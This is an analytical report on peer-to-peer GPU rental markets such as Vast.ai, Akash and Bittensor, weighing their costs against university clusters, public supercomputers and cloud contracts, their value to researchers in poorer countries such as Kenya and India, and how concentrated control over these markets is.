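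Finding the $2,100 is difficult, since 85% of respondents in the same survey had no cloud budget. A university cluster is usually free to its users, so even a very cheap rental looks expensive by comparison. The people most likely to gain have a little money but no cluster, or are at the back of the queue for one. Waits could reach two or three days, and longer before conference deadlines. Students often have the lowest priority. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025) quotes experts who said that researchers took up most of the time on university machines and that the free online service many teachers used instead couldn't handle advanced projects.

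### Public supercomputers under pressure

Governments in rich countries already offer researchers free computing. Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation that the government commissioned from the consultancy London Economics. Researchers at 43 universities led 414 projects, and a large majority of surveyed users said the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. The machines had enough capacity for everyone during the period studied, but the evaluators saw signs that this was ending as the government also began to allocate time to start-ups.

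A second British study, by the consultancy Technopolis, found that national facilities provide just under a third of the computing that academics use. That share is probably too high, because the survey over-represented people who already used those facilities. The study's forecast, which puts current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of Britain's demand for advanced computing, is harder to believe. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours would keep 565,000 H100s busy all year, more than SpaceX's two Colossus sites held at the end of 2025, so the demand estimate and the 15% share can't be measuring the same thing.

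In the United States, a programme called ACCESS gives out time on shared machines and has served more than 2,000 institutions. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the most research-intensive universities accounted for 71% of the users of these national machines from 2014 to 2023, and about three-quarters of the computing time. The future of both schemes is also unsettled. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027, and a new $35 million operations centre is still working out how a permanent NAIRR will run.

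Public supply of computing is lagging behind demand. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a 2026 study for the main US science funder, found that the number of users and the cost of hardware were rising faster than public investment. In Australia, Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* (2026) reported that an inquiry had heard that the supercomputer, Setonix, could close if the government doesn't replace it. Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026) reported that Australian academics are already turning to private facilities that may not suit their work.

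A peer-to-peer market could take some of this overflow. Fifty small fine-tuning runs don't need a supercomputer's fast links, and moving them would free the machine for jobs that do. A renter also doesn't have to write a proposal or work at a well-connected university. But rentals cost money and the supercomputer was free, so a public agency that wanted researchers to move their small jobs would have to give them money for rentals.

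### Buying a cluster or renting one

Universities with enough money can buy their own GPUs. In October, The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026) reported a plan, not yet final, for a cluster about as large as the one at Harvard's Kempner Institute, which has roughly 1,100 GPUs. At October's transaction price for an H100, the same sum would rent

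$25,000,000 ÷ ($2.74 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 1,040 GPUs

for a year. The two numbers are close, but they leave out different things.

| | Buying about 1,100 GPUs | Renting about 1,040 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| How long they last | Several years | One year |
| Power, cooling and space | Extra | Included |
| Staff | Extra, to run the machines and help users | Extra, mainly to help users |
| Type of chip | Not announced | H100 |
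| Resale value | Harvard keeps it | None |

A rough calculation shows how much the omissions matter. Suppose each GPU, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, and the cluster needs ten engineers at $200,000 a year each. Running it then costs about $4 million a year, half for power and half for staff. Including the purchase price, the total over five years is $45 million for 48 million GPU-hours, or $0.94 an hour if the GPUs never stand idle. Buying would be cheaper for Harvard than renting if it kept the GPUs busy more than 34% of the time. But H100 rents will probably fall as the chips age, and if they averaged half of October's price, the threshold would be 68%.

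Harvard could probably meet either threshold, since Bernardo Sabatini, co-director of the Kempner Institute, called demand for GPUs around the university "essentially infinite". A small college that needs eight GPUs for two months a year would use its own only 17% of the time, so it should rent.

The type of chip could greatly change the comparison. Harvard's figures of $25 million for 1,100 GPUs imply about $22,700 per GPU. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which looks at second-hand GPUs as a cheaper alternative, cites a quote of $600,000 for a server with eight B200s. At that price, $25 million would buy about 330 B200s, equivalent to around 750 H100s. Harvard's plan may therefore include older or cheaper models. In the existing Kempner cluster, 808 of the 1,144 GPUs are H100s or H200s, and the rest are other models.

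Harvard also couldn't get the same thing from a peer-to-peer market at a similar hourly price. The Harvard Crimson reports that Kempner's standard rules limit each user to 16 GPUs at once. Two eight-GPU rentals would match that limit for separate jobs. But Sabatini wants the new cluster for problems that use many GPUs for months, which usually need fast links between them. Harvard Medical School also keeps its own, more secure cluster for sensitive medical data, and it could hardly send that data to a stranger's PC.

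### What start-ups can't sign

Start-ups often have more money for GPUs than academics do, but they can't predict how many they will need. In early 2026 sellers' terms got worse for them. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had raised its prices by more than 20% and was requiring smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Renting eight H100s for three years costs about $494,000 at $2.35 per GPU per hour, SemiAnalysis' price for one-year contracts in March. Renting them for one month at $2.74 per GPU per hour costs about $16,000. A start-up that might change its product or run out of money within a year has good reason to avoid the three-year contract, even though the hourly price is lower.

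Minimum orders can be just as awkward. *AquiLLM* (2026) describes a research assistant for astronomers that needs only one H100. Amazon's ordinary H100 server has eight and costs $55.04 an hour, or about $482,000 a year. A single H100 at a specialist cloud such as RunPod costs $2 to $3.50 an hour, or $17,500 to $30,700 a year. Vast.ai suits small customers even better because it bills by the second and requires a minimum deposit of only $5. The astronomers paid neither Amazon's price nor RunPod's because they had a free ACCESS allocation.

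Small buyers also have to wait behind large ones, because a data-centre owner with limited stock has an incentive to prefer one customer who reserves thousands of GPUs for years. Even Nvidia's own researchers sometimes can't get more GPUs because the company has already sold them, according to Bryan Catanzaro, who leads work on its open models (Fortune, 2026).

Some start-ups have responded by buying hardware. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes companies that resell GPU capacity leased from clouds and were finding it harder to lease enough. Buying can also make financial sense for a company that runs its GPUs day and night. At $2.74 an hour, renting an H100 for about 12 and a half months costs $25,000, roughly the price of buying one, though an owner also has to pay for servers, power and repairs.

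Scattered machines are best suited to inference, so these companies ought to be natural customers for peer-to-peer markets. Some bought chips instead, which suggests that they wanted a reliable supply or larger machines than most hosts own.

Peer-to-peer markets do even less about the shortage of connected clusters. A start-up that can't find 64 linked H100s at a neocloud can't assemble them from eight unrelated hosts with eight GPUs each, for the same reasons that limit decentralized training. Prime Intellect's larger clusters come from data-centre companies and so depend on the same supply. A peer-to-peer market does let a start-up test an idea on one server without a long commitment. If the surplus that appeared in late November lasts, neoclouds may bring back shorter contracts, which would shrink this advantage.

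### Credits and shared models

Peer-to-peer markets also compete with the free credits that large cloud companies give to start-ups and researchers. These credits are better than any discount while they last, but they work only on the giver's cloud. A project built around that cloud's tools can be expensive to move once the credits run out. Renters who package their software in a container, as Vast.ai requires, can change suppliers more easily.

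For very large models, sharing a running copy can make more sense than renting hardware. *NNsight and NDIF*, by Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, introduced NDIF, a service that lets researchers study the internals of models too big for them to run. Just loading a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes at least 17 H100s. If 20 groups each need it for an hour a day, they can share one copy instead of each assembling those GPUs. But they can study only the models the service hosts.

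### When GPUs aren't the main shortage

Many researchers are short of skilled staff or data. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that more of them named talent than compute as a limit on their choice of projects. Respondents also rejected projects for lack of data more often than for lack of compute. *Resource Democratization* reports similar findings from over 500 participants and warns that subsidizing compute alone could make inequality worse, presumably because groups that already have data and skilled staff can make better use of it.

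Rich and poor institutions alike need staff as well as GPUs. Harvard's Kempner Institute has a computing budget of $150 million over 15 years, which includes engineers' salaries. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) recommends hiring research software engineers to work directly with scientists, as well as providing more GPUs. Allen and Taufer note that academics at poorer institutions have less time because they teach more and get less help with grant applications. Renting GPUs peer-to-peer saves them from writing a proposal, but leaves them to choose a host, install the software and recover from failures on their own.

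The best reply is that averages hide large differences between researchers. In both surveys that stressed talent, many respondents may have had projects that needed little compute, though *Resource Democratization* found that heavy users did want more. Opinion was divided in the 2023 survey of language researchers, where about 34% often or always thought that more compute could make their work more valuable and 31% rarely or never did. These surveys also mostly reached active researchers, so they missed people who had given up or never started.

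A student who already has the data and the skills may need only a few hundred dollars of rented GPU time to carry out a project. A department with nobody to set up the job would get more from hiring an engineer. A $100,000 salary would otherwise pay for about 36,500 H100-hours at $2.74 an hour, enough to repeat all the experiments in *Follow the Winners* six times.

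## What poorer countries gain

Advocates apply their fourth premise to countries as well as to universities and start-ups. A country can get compute in three ways: its people can rent GPUs abroad, a company can install GPUs in the country, or its own firms and public bodies can control the GPUs they use. Peer-to-peer markets mainly offer the first. If a student in Nairobi rents a GPU in Germany, the student gets the work done, but Kenya has no more GPUs than before.

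*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) similarly distinguishes between how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

### Where the chips are

The three researchers checked which cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) offered AI chips, looking at nine American, Chinese and European providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions did, in 33 countries. Nine of those countries had chips suited only to inference, while the other 24 also had chips suited to training. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with such a region, and South Africa the only African one.

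The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains that this method shows whether a region offers a type of chip, but not how many it has. A region with fifty GPUs therefore counts the same as one with 50,000. The census also leaves out small local cloud providers, and it would miss a host who rents out a few cards on Vast.ai.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) compares countries' compute with their population and income. It uses a public list of the 500 fastest supercomputers and commercial data on co-location centres, where companies rent space for their own servers.

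| Share of world total | Population | GDP | Supercomputing capacity | Co-location capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 18% | 64% | 97% | 77% |
| China | 17% | 17% | 2% | 7% |
| All other countries | 65% | 19% | 1% | 16% |

The countries in the last row have 19% of world GDP and 16% of co-location capacity, so low income could explain most of their shortage of ordinary data centres, but not why they have only 1% of supercomputing capacity. The World Bank calls these figures indicative and thinks the supercomputer list understates China's share.

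Companies in poorer countries could already rent from American cloud providers, but few seem to do so. In 2023, lower-middle-income countries bought 2% of US exports of cloud computing and data storage, and low-income countries bought almost none. These trade statistics miss a great deal, since the $8.3 billion of exports they record equals only 4% of the three largest cloud providers' revenue.

Data on individuals suggest a large unmet need for compute. The UN Development Programme analysed compute use among 11,000 data scientists in Zindi, an African network. Its *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power* reports that 1% had GPUs at work and another 4% could pay for access. The other 95% relied on limited free tools, according to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025).

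### A hundred GPU-hours in Kenya and the United States

An RTX 4090 cost $0.46 an hour on Vast.ai on 3 December, or $46 for 100 hours a month. An H100 costs about $269 for the same time at $2.69 an hour, the price implied by the low end of Vast.ai's figures for hosts' earnings. GDP per person in 2024 was about $2,200 in Kenya, or roughly $183 a month, and about $85,000 in the United States, or roughly $7,080 a month.

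| 100 hours a month | Cost | Share of Kenyan GDP per person | Share of US GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 on Vast.ai | $46 | 25% | 0.6% |
| H100 on Vast.ai | $269 | 147% | 3.8% |
| H100 at AWS's ordinary rate | $688 | 375% | 9.7% |

GDP per person is only a rough measure of income, and a Kenyan lecturer or programmer probably earns well above the average. But by that measure, the same rental takes about 39 times as large a share of the average Kenyan's income as of the average American's. A gaming card, which is enough to fine-tune a small model, is expensive but manageable, but most people can't afford an H100 without a grant or an employer to pay for it.

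Buying a GPU is even harder. *Bridging the new digital divide*, from the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, puts the price of one at 75% of Kenya's GDP per person. That is about $1,650, roughly the price of a good gaming card, and enough to rent a 4090 for 100 hours a month for three years. An H100 at $25,000 would cost more than eleven years of average income.

Prices seem to strongly support the claim that peer-to-peer markets widen access to compute for small jobs. But there is no direct evidence of how many people in poorer countries rent from these markets, or what they achieve by doing so. The rest of the case has to rely on research on cloud computing in general.

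### Obstacles besides price

Most researchers in poorer countries earn local currency and pay for GPUs in dollars. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) lists this among the obstacles for people who test AI systems in Africa. If a currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, a grant in that currency buys a third fewer GPU-hours. Renters also need a way to pay. The marketplace Lium accepts cards and cryptocurrency, according to MiningBoard, a listing of GPU rental markets. Cryptocurrency could help renters whose bank cards don't work abroad, if they can buy it legally and without high fees.

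Slow internet hinders some jobs more than others, depending on how much data the renter must upload. Over a third of respondents to a survey described in *Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (2025) named unreliable or expensive internet as a barrier to learning about AI. A renter can download an open-weight model straight to the host's machine, so only the renter's own data has to cross the slow connection. A hundred million tokens of English text are about 400 megabytes and would take 11 minutes to upload at 5 megabits per second. At the same speed, 500 gigabytes of medical scans would take more than nine days.

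Distance adds a delay that a faster connection cannot remove. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message from Nairobi to Frankfurt and back takes at least 0.06 seconds. This does not matter for an overnight fine-tuning job, but the World Bank warns that delays can spoil live speech recognition or robot control.

Power cuts are a reason to rent GPUs abroad. Only a quarter of Nigeria's installed generating capacity is available in practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026). A job on a German machine keeps running during a power cut in Lagos, though the renter may keep paying after the job finishes if they have no power to log in and stop the rental.

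A shortage of skills is harder to overcome. The World Bank reports that free cloud credits often go unused in developing countries because too few people know how to set up and manage cloud systems. Cheap compute won't do much for people who lack these skills, especially when it comes with less technical support.

Sanctions and privacy law can also limit the use of these markets. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that export controls and sanctions let outside governments restrict access to compute. Vast.ai is an American company, so it must obey US sanctions even when the host and the renter are both elsewhere. Privacy law raises a different problem because Vast.ai shows renters which country a machine is in but not which company runs it, as Nanos, Nishball and Patel found in *ClusterMAX 2.0*. A Kenyan clinic could therefore check which country its patient records were going to,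 but not who would hold them.

### Earning money as a host

Advocates also hope that people in poorer countries will earn money by renting out GPUs. Vast.ai collects data on where its hosts' machines are, but only registered hosts can see that data, according to *GPU Market Metrics*, part of its documentation. Nobody seems to have published a count by country. Vast.ai's recruitment page, *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, mentions "hundreds of hosts" in total, so there can't be many in most poor countries.

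Studies of two related kinds of computer give a rough idea of where hosts might be. *Multiple Sides of 36 Coins* (2025) tracked the machines that run cryptocurrency networks and found over half of them in the United States and Germany. Nine countries, all rich except China, had more than 80%. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) looked for publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware, and found them in 157 countries and territories. The top five (China, the United States, Germany, France and Hong Kong) accounted for 70% of observations. Neither study measured GPUs for rent, and both recorded where a machine was rather than where its owner lived.

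Even a poor country with few hosts today could gain more if hosting paid well there. Suppose a Kenyan who already has a suitable computer buys an RTX 4090 for $2,500, including shipping and import taxes. Customers rent the card 60% of the time at $0.46 an hour, of which the host receives about $0.37. The card draws 450 watts while working.

| Electricity per kilowatt-hour | Host's monthly profit | Months to pay off the card |
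|---|---|---|
| $0.08, as Lin and Zhang assume | $145 | 17 |
| $0.22, roughly the price for Kenyan households | $118 | 21 |
| $0.50, a plausible cost for a small diesel generator | $63 | 40 |

A profit of $118 a month is nearly two-thirds of Kenya's GDP per person but less than 2% of America's. The best argument for hosting in poorer countries is that a sum few Americans would bother with could make a real difference to a Kenyan household.

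But the host first has to find $2,500, more than a year's average income, and rents could fall before the host earns that back. Few people have an idle card where one costs most of a year's income, so the usual argument for hosting, which depends on already owning one, rarely applies. Power cuts also do more harm to a host than to a renter, because they lower the machine's reliability score on Vast.ai and can interrupt a job the host has agreed to keep running. A battery large enough to prevent this would lengthen the payback time.

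A data centre might do better. Many African operators have under-used racks, according to the World Economic Forum, partly because they can't be sure of enough local demand. A global marketplace could bring them foreign customers, but it wouldn't solve the steep GPU prices and long delivery times that the Forum says small African buyers face. And if foreign customers outbid local researchers, Africans might seldom get to use any GPUs the continent gains.

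### India's subsidized GPUs

The IndiaAI Mission is a government programme with a budget of about 104 billion rupees, nearly half of it for computing. It signs up private cloud companies, decides who may use their GPUs and pays part of the bill. By March 2026 it had 38,231 GPUs and had approved 190 projects, according to New Kerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The government plans to expand to 58,000 GPUs (Elets eGov, 2026).

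The advertised price is 65 rupees per GPU-hour, or about $0.72 at 90 rupees to the dollar, but an H100 costs more. An analysis on the personal website veda.ng found a price of 153 rupees ($1.70) in the tender results and argued that the 65-rupee rate applies only to entry-level chips. The 65-rupee figure may also be a rough average after subsidy. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* gave an average price of 115.85 rupees, which a 40% subsidy would reduce to about 70.

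One large deal supports the 40% figure. The start-up Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s for six months at a total cost of 2.47 billion rupees, according to Indian press reports cited by veda.ng. The government covered 40% of the cost, and its contribution may convert into a 1% to 2% stake in the company. The total cost works out to about 138 rupees per GPU-hour. Sarvam paid 83 rupees ($0.92) of that, around a third of Vast.ai's $2.69. The deal also provided far more hardware than the Covenant-72B run had.

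Yet most of India's subsidized GPUs have been idle. The Economic Times reported that providers had committed 33,099 GPUs and the programme had assigned 12,638 to users, but only 7,418 were running, or 22% of those committed. For *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) interviewed people in the industry about the scheme's problems. One said that a seven-day limit on leases made fine-tuning risky. Another pointed to past outages at a public supercomputer and feared that first-come, first-served allocation would favour institutions with staff to write proposals.

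A peer-to-peer market avoids some of this friction because renters don't have to apply. But India's experience also supports the point that GPUs are often not the main shortage. Several of Singh's interviewees were more worried about finding data and experienced staff. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that even 50,000 H100s wouldn't make up for a lack of training text in Indian languages.

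A government could give researchers vouchers to spend on a peer-to-peer market. South Korea already gives start-ups vouchers worth up to $33,000 for local clouds. The World Bank warns that such schemes are costly to maintain, tend to favour established start-ups and prestigious universities, and do nothing about the scarcity of chips. Vouchers for a peer-to-peer market could reach more people if a student could get one without a long application. But much of the money would probably go to hosts abroad, whereas South Korea's vouchers support domestic providers.

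### Less dependence, or a different kind

Researchers disagree about whether renting foreign compute makes a country less dependent. CSET argues that complete independence in AI is economically and technologically out of reach for most countries. Brookings (2026) instead recommends "managed interdependence", which includes using several suppliers and being able to move work between them. On this view, a peer-to-peer market helps because it adds many small suppliers and renters can move containerized jobs between hosts.

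Adan and colleagues are more doubtful about access without control. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and asked who decided what to test, and who controlled the compute, data, funding and access to models. Projects that designed their own tests but depended on others for these resources never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and comes from public documents, but it shows how people can take part in AI research without being able to continue it on their own terms.

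The same study also gives a reason to prefer paid rental to free credits. Adan and colleagues treat a grant as under a research group's control while the funding lasts, but free credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, a Kenyan laboratory that spends its own grant on Vast.ai has more control than one that relies on free credits from Google, even though neither owns any chips.

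Much of the disagreement depends on which threat a country fears. Having hundreds of other hosts to choose from is useful protection if one cloud company doubles its prices or ends its credits. It helps much less if the United States restricts access to AI chips, because the hosts overwhelmingly use American-designed chips and Vast.ai has to follow American law. India's programme offers more protection because its GPUs are in India, but the country still needs foreign companies to supply new chips.

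A country that fears being cut off could buy older GPUs and use them for longer. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) explores this option for Brazil and Mexico, aiming for useful national models rather than ones that match the frontier. Older chips need more electricity for the same amount of computation, which is a serious drawback where power is scarce.

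## Who controls a peer-to-peer market

The advocates' fifth premise is that control of these markets is as dispersed as the hardware. This can be checked against the four powers that Lin and Zhang distinguish: owning the compute, keeping the records of jobs and payments, judging the work, and releasing the money. They treat the four as independent, so one can be dispersed while the others stay concentrated.

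The table compares Vast.ai and Akash with Bittensor, the network whose participants trained Covenant-72B. Bittensor mostly pays people for AI tasks rather than for hours of machine time, and it pays in its own token, TAO.

| Power | Vast.ai | Akash | Bittensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the compute | Independent hosts | Mostly data-centre firms, with home GPUs on trial | Independent "miners" |
| Writing the history | The company | Akash's own blockchain | Bittensor's own blockchain |
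| Judging the work | The company's tests | Auditors, in practice mainly the core developer | "Validators", weighted by their stake |
| Releasing the money | The company | Blockchain escrow, under rules that token holders can change | The blockchain, under rules that three key-holders can change |

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways a training run can be centralized. It is algorithmically centralized if every update passes through one server, and operationally centralized if one organization assigns the work, monitors the GPUs and manages the resources. At the time, they knew of no fully decentralized training protocol. Covenant-72B largely avoided algorithmic centralization, since each peer downloaded the other peers' updates, but its organizers still capped each round at 20 peers and a validator decided whose updates counted. Similarly,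 a renter's job on Vast.ai runs on the host's machine, but the company manages nearly everything else.

### Nvidia and the large hosts

Nvidia keeps some control over its gaming cards after selling them. In late 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers, the software that gaming cards need, to forbid data-centre use except for blockchain work. The rule poses little risk to a gamer renting out one card at home, but a host with a warehouse full of RTX 4090s depends on Nvidia not enforcing it. Votes on Akash or Bittensor cannot change Nvidia's terms.

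Large hosts could also have a lot of power, but none of the three markets seems to publish the share of supply that comes from its biggest hosts. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *Akash Network*, found 64 active providers listed, though they couldn't get an H100 or H200 from any of them. Akash Network reported more than 1,000 GPUs in 2025. If 64 hosts shared 1,000 GPUs equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 156, which is very low. If 63 of them had one GPU each, the last would have 94% of the supply and the index would be about 8,800. *SoK* (2025), a survey of ways to measure blockchain decentralization, includes a simple count of the parties as one measure, but a count of 64 hosts is consistent with almost any distribution of power.

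### What Vast.ai decides

Vast.ai lets hosts set their own prices and renters choose between them, but the company does nearly everything else. It tests each machine, calculates its reliability score, bills the renter, keeps a fifth of the payment and pays the host the rest. A host who thinks the score is unfair has to raise it with Vast.ai, and a host who moves to another market can't transfer the score.

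Premise 5 therefore fails for Vast.ai, which doesn't claim to meet it. Lin and Zhang defend starting with a central operator, because a useful service needs someone accountable for delivery. In BeeNet, their example of an early network, the operator still distributes the jobs, runs the audits and keeps the accounts in internal credits. When Lin and Zhang sent BeeNet 32 requests, every answer had the same RTX 4090 cluster label, so the test couldn't show how independent owners' machines behave.

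### Akash's auditors and voters

Akash's designers tried to avoid having a single authority decide which hosts to trust. Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* proposed a web of trust, in which each renter decides whose word to accept about a host. In practice, Akash Network's instructions suggested using only servers that Akash Network had signed, which meant trusting Overclock Labs, the core developer, as the auditor. The process described in Akash Network's *Provider Audit* is the only route to an official badge, and it excludes hosts who use dynamic DNS, a common way to keep a home computer reachable when its internet address changes. A hobbyist might therefore be able to list a machine but not get it certified.

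Akash Network's *AEP 86*, a proposed replacement, acknowledges that the present system doesn't scale and that human accreditors slow it down. It would sort hosts into five levels. The lowest requires only registration. The middle level requires an auditor to check that the machine performs as advertised, and the host to post a bond it can lose for misrepresenting its hardware. The top level requires a business registration, an inspection of the data centre and a human response to critical incidents within an hour. If two auditors' ratings of the same host differ by more than one level, the system voids both ratings and freezes the auditors' bonds.

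Several competing auditors would be better than one. But Akash's governance process would approve them and manage the keys that certify a host's software, so much of the power would move from Overclock Labs to token holders. The higher levels also favour large hosts over a person with one gaming PC, because a data centre can spread the cost of an inspection and a night shift over hundreds of GPUs.

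Token holders can also change how everybody pays. Renters on Akash used to be able to pay in USDC, a digital dollar. Javed (2026), in *Q1 2026 Report*, explains that this weakened demand for Akash's own token, AKT. After a vote, the network switched in March 2026 to a system that uses each payment to buy AKT on the open market, then destroys the AKT to create a dollar-pegged credit. Javed says that renters and hosts still get stable prices, but the people who voted owned AKT and stood to gain from the added demand.

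Whoever chooses the options for a vote has power before it takes place. Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, announced in October 2025 that the project would leave its own blockchain, according to The Block's *Akash Network to deprecate its Cosmos chain, begin search for new network*. Akash Network's *Akash on Shared Security* then invited other blockchains to apply, with Overclock Labs as "primary evaluator" and Osuri as the contact. Voters were later asked to approve a single destination, and 97.3% of the vote backed moving the token to Solana. They could still have rejected the move, a power Vast.ai's customers did not have.

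### Stake on Bittensor

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each with an owner who sets the task and the rules. There were 128 in March 2026, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Miners do the work, validators score it, and the network pays both in newly created tokens. For years, 41% of these tokens went to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. Since October, owners have been able to choose the split and take up to 33%, according to Bittensor's *Releases*.

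A validator's influence depends on its stake, which is the TAO that it and its supporters have locked up. Suppose three validators with 60%, 25% and 15% of a subnet's stake score the same miner at 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The software looks for the highest score that validators with at least half the stake support. Only 40% of the stake supports 0.8, so the software cuts the two higher scores to 0.2, and the miner ends up with 0.2 even though two of the three validators rated the work highly. The rule stops a minority from inflating a friend's score, but it also lets whoever has most of the stake decide the result.

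*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) measured how concentrated that stake was, using 6.7 million daily records of 121,567 wallets across 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority.

The 90% figure overstates the problem because it includes miners, who don't judge the work. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. The median Herfindahl-Hirschman index for validators' stake was 0.06 (600 on the 10,000-point scale), about the same as if 17 validators held equal stakes. By this measure, validators' stake is less concentrated than ownership of the world's AI compute, which has an index of at least 1,240. But one person can control many wallets, so the real concentration of stake could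 be much higher.

Concentration was lower in larger and older subnets, but it stopped falling after about six months, at the equivalent of roughly a dozen equal wallets. Lui and Sun also found that validators' rewards followed their stake closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95, while miners' rewards correlated only weakly with their trust scores, at 0.10 to 0.30. These results suggest that money affects rewards more than reputation does, but they don't prove that the network underpays good work, because validators themselves assign the trust scores.

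Lui and Sun suggest counting stake only up to the 88th percentile. A rich holder could get around this cap by dividing the stake among several wallets, unless the network could tell who owned them. Their data predate a redesign on 13 February 2025 that changed how subnets compete for new tokens. Both authors work for FLock.io, a rival project. Later figures are incomplete. Bittensor reported in July 2026 that nearly half of all TAO was in the root network, the part of the system where holders stake across all subnets. In September one company, Yuma, announced it had more than $200 million staked, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. All TAO in circulation was worth about $3.4 billion in March.

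### Three keys

Holding stake in Bittensor gives no vote on changes to its software. Bittensor's *Governance* states that "there is no on-chain voting today" and that three members of the Opentensor Foundation, the network's founding organization, hold the keys to upgrades. Any two of the three keys are enough. Bittensor's developer documentation calls this a "centralized model" that helped the network get started. According to an earlier version of *Governance*, in late 2024 a proposal needed approval from more than half of a senate of leading validators. The developers have since removed the senate.

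Bittensor's *Governance Plan* sets out a new system in which a group of up to 20 selected people could submit proposals, and two of the three key-holders would have to approve each one. Up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners would then have one or two days to block it, which would take 51% of them, or 17 if all the seats were full. Otherwise, the change would go ahead. The developers hadn't launched this system by August 2026, and the release notes up to October don't mention a launch.

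A few people also maintain the software that everybody uses. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reported that the foundation transferred nine of its main code repositories to a new organization, Latent 11, in April 2026. The repositories included Bittensor's only client, the program that participants use to connect to the network. Anyone can copy the open-source code, but the copy would start without the network's users or a token in demand.

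### The Covenant AI dispute

On 9 April 2026, a week after that transfer, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the three-key arrangement "decentralization theatre" and said that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, controlled it in practice. The Block reported that Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's three subnets, taking away its control of its chat channels, retiring its infrastructure and selling tokens to pressure the company.

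Steeves denied most of this the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). Steeves claimed to have no power to suspend payments, but admitted selling some of the three subnets' tokens because the subnets weren't running. The sales came to less than 1% of what Steeves had invested in Dare's teams. Steeves also admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting other people's criticism in a chat channel, but didn't respond to the claim about controlling the three keys.

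Others suspected Dare. TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the Bittensor community, asked in *The Bittensor Schism* whether the exit was a $10 million "rug pull", in which founders cash in their tokens and abandon a project. The public evidence doesn't settle who behaved worse, but Bittensor's documentation confirms the three keys. By Steeves's own account, selling a subnet's tokens also reduces the payments it receives, so a large holder can cut a project's income without any special privilege.

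Miners who had no part in the quarrel also lost money. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and to about $262 by the next day, so miners across the network lost over a fifth of the value of any TAO they had earned but not yet sold. Vast.ai hosts don't face this risk because they earn dollars.

The aftermath partly supports the advocates. Miners began to revive the three abandoned subnets from their open-source code within days, according to MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026). If Vast.ai had closed, its hosts could hardly have restarted it that way. Bittensor also changed its rules in July so that people who lock up enough of a subnet's tokens can take ownership of it. In August the developers set the threshold at 18% for a single wallet. The change makes it harder for a departing owner to take a subnet with them, though it also makes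 it easier for a rich investor to acquire one.

### Why one market tends to win

Lin and Zhang describe a feedback loop between hosts and renters. More hosts mean shorter queues and lower prices, which attract more renters. More renters keep each card busier, which raises hosts' earnings and attracts more hosts.

A host's income is the hourly price, times the share of time the card is rented, times the share of the price that the host keeps. Suppose an established market rents out a card 60% of the time and takes a fifth of the price. The host then receives the full price for the equivalent of 48% of all hours. A new market that charges nothing but finds customers only 30% of the time is worth much less. The established market could raise its cut to 50% before the host would do better by leaving:

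(1 − 0.5) × 60% = 30%.

Hosts are harder to exploit if they can list idle cards on several markets at once. But a renter with an eight-day job can tie up a machine for all eight days, and the host has to build a separate track record on each market.

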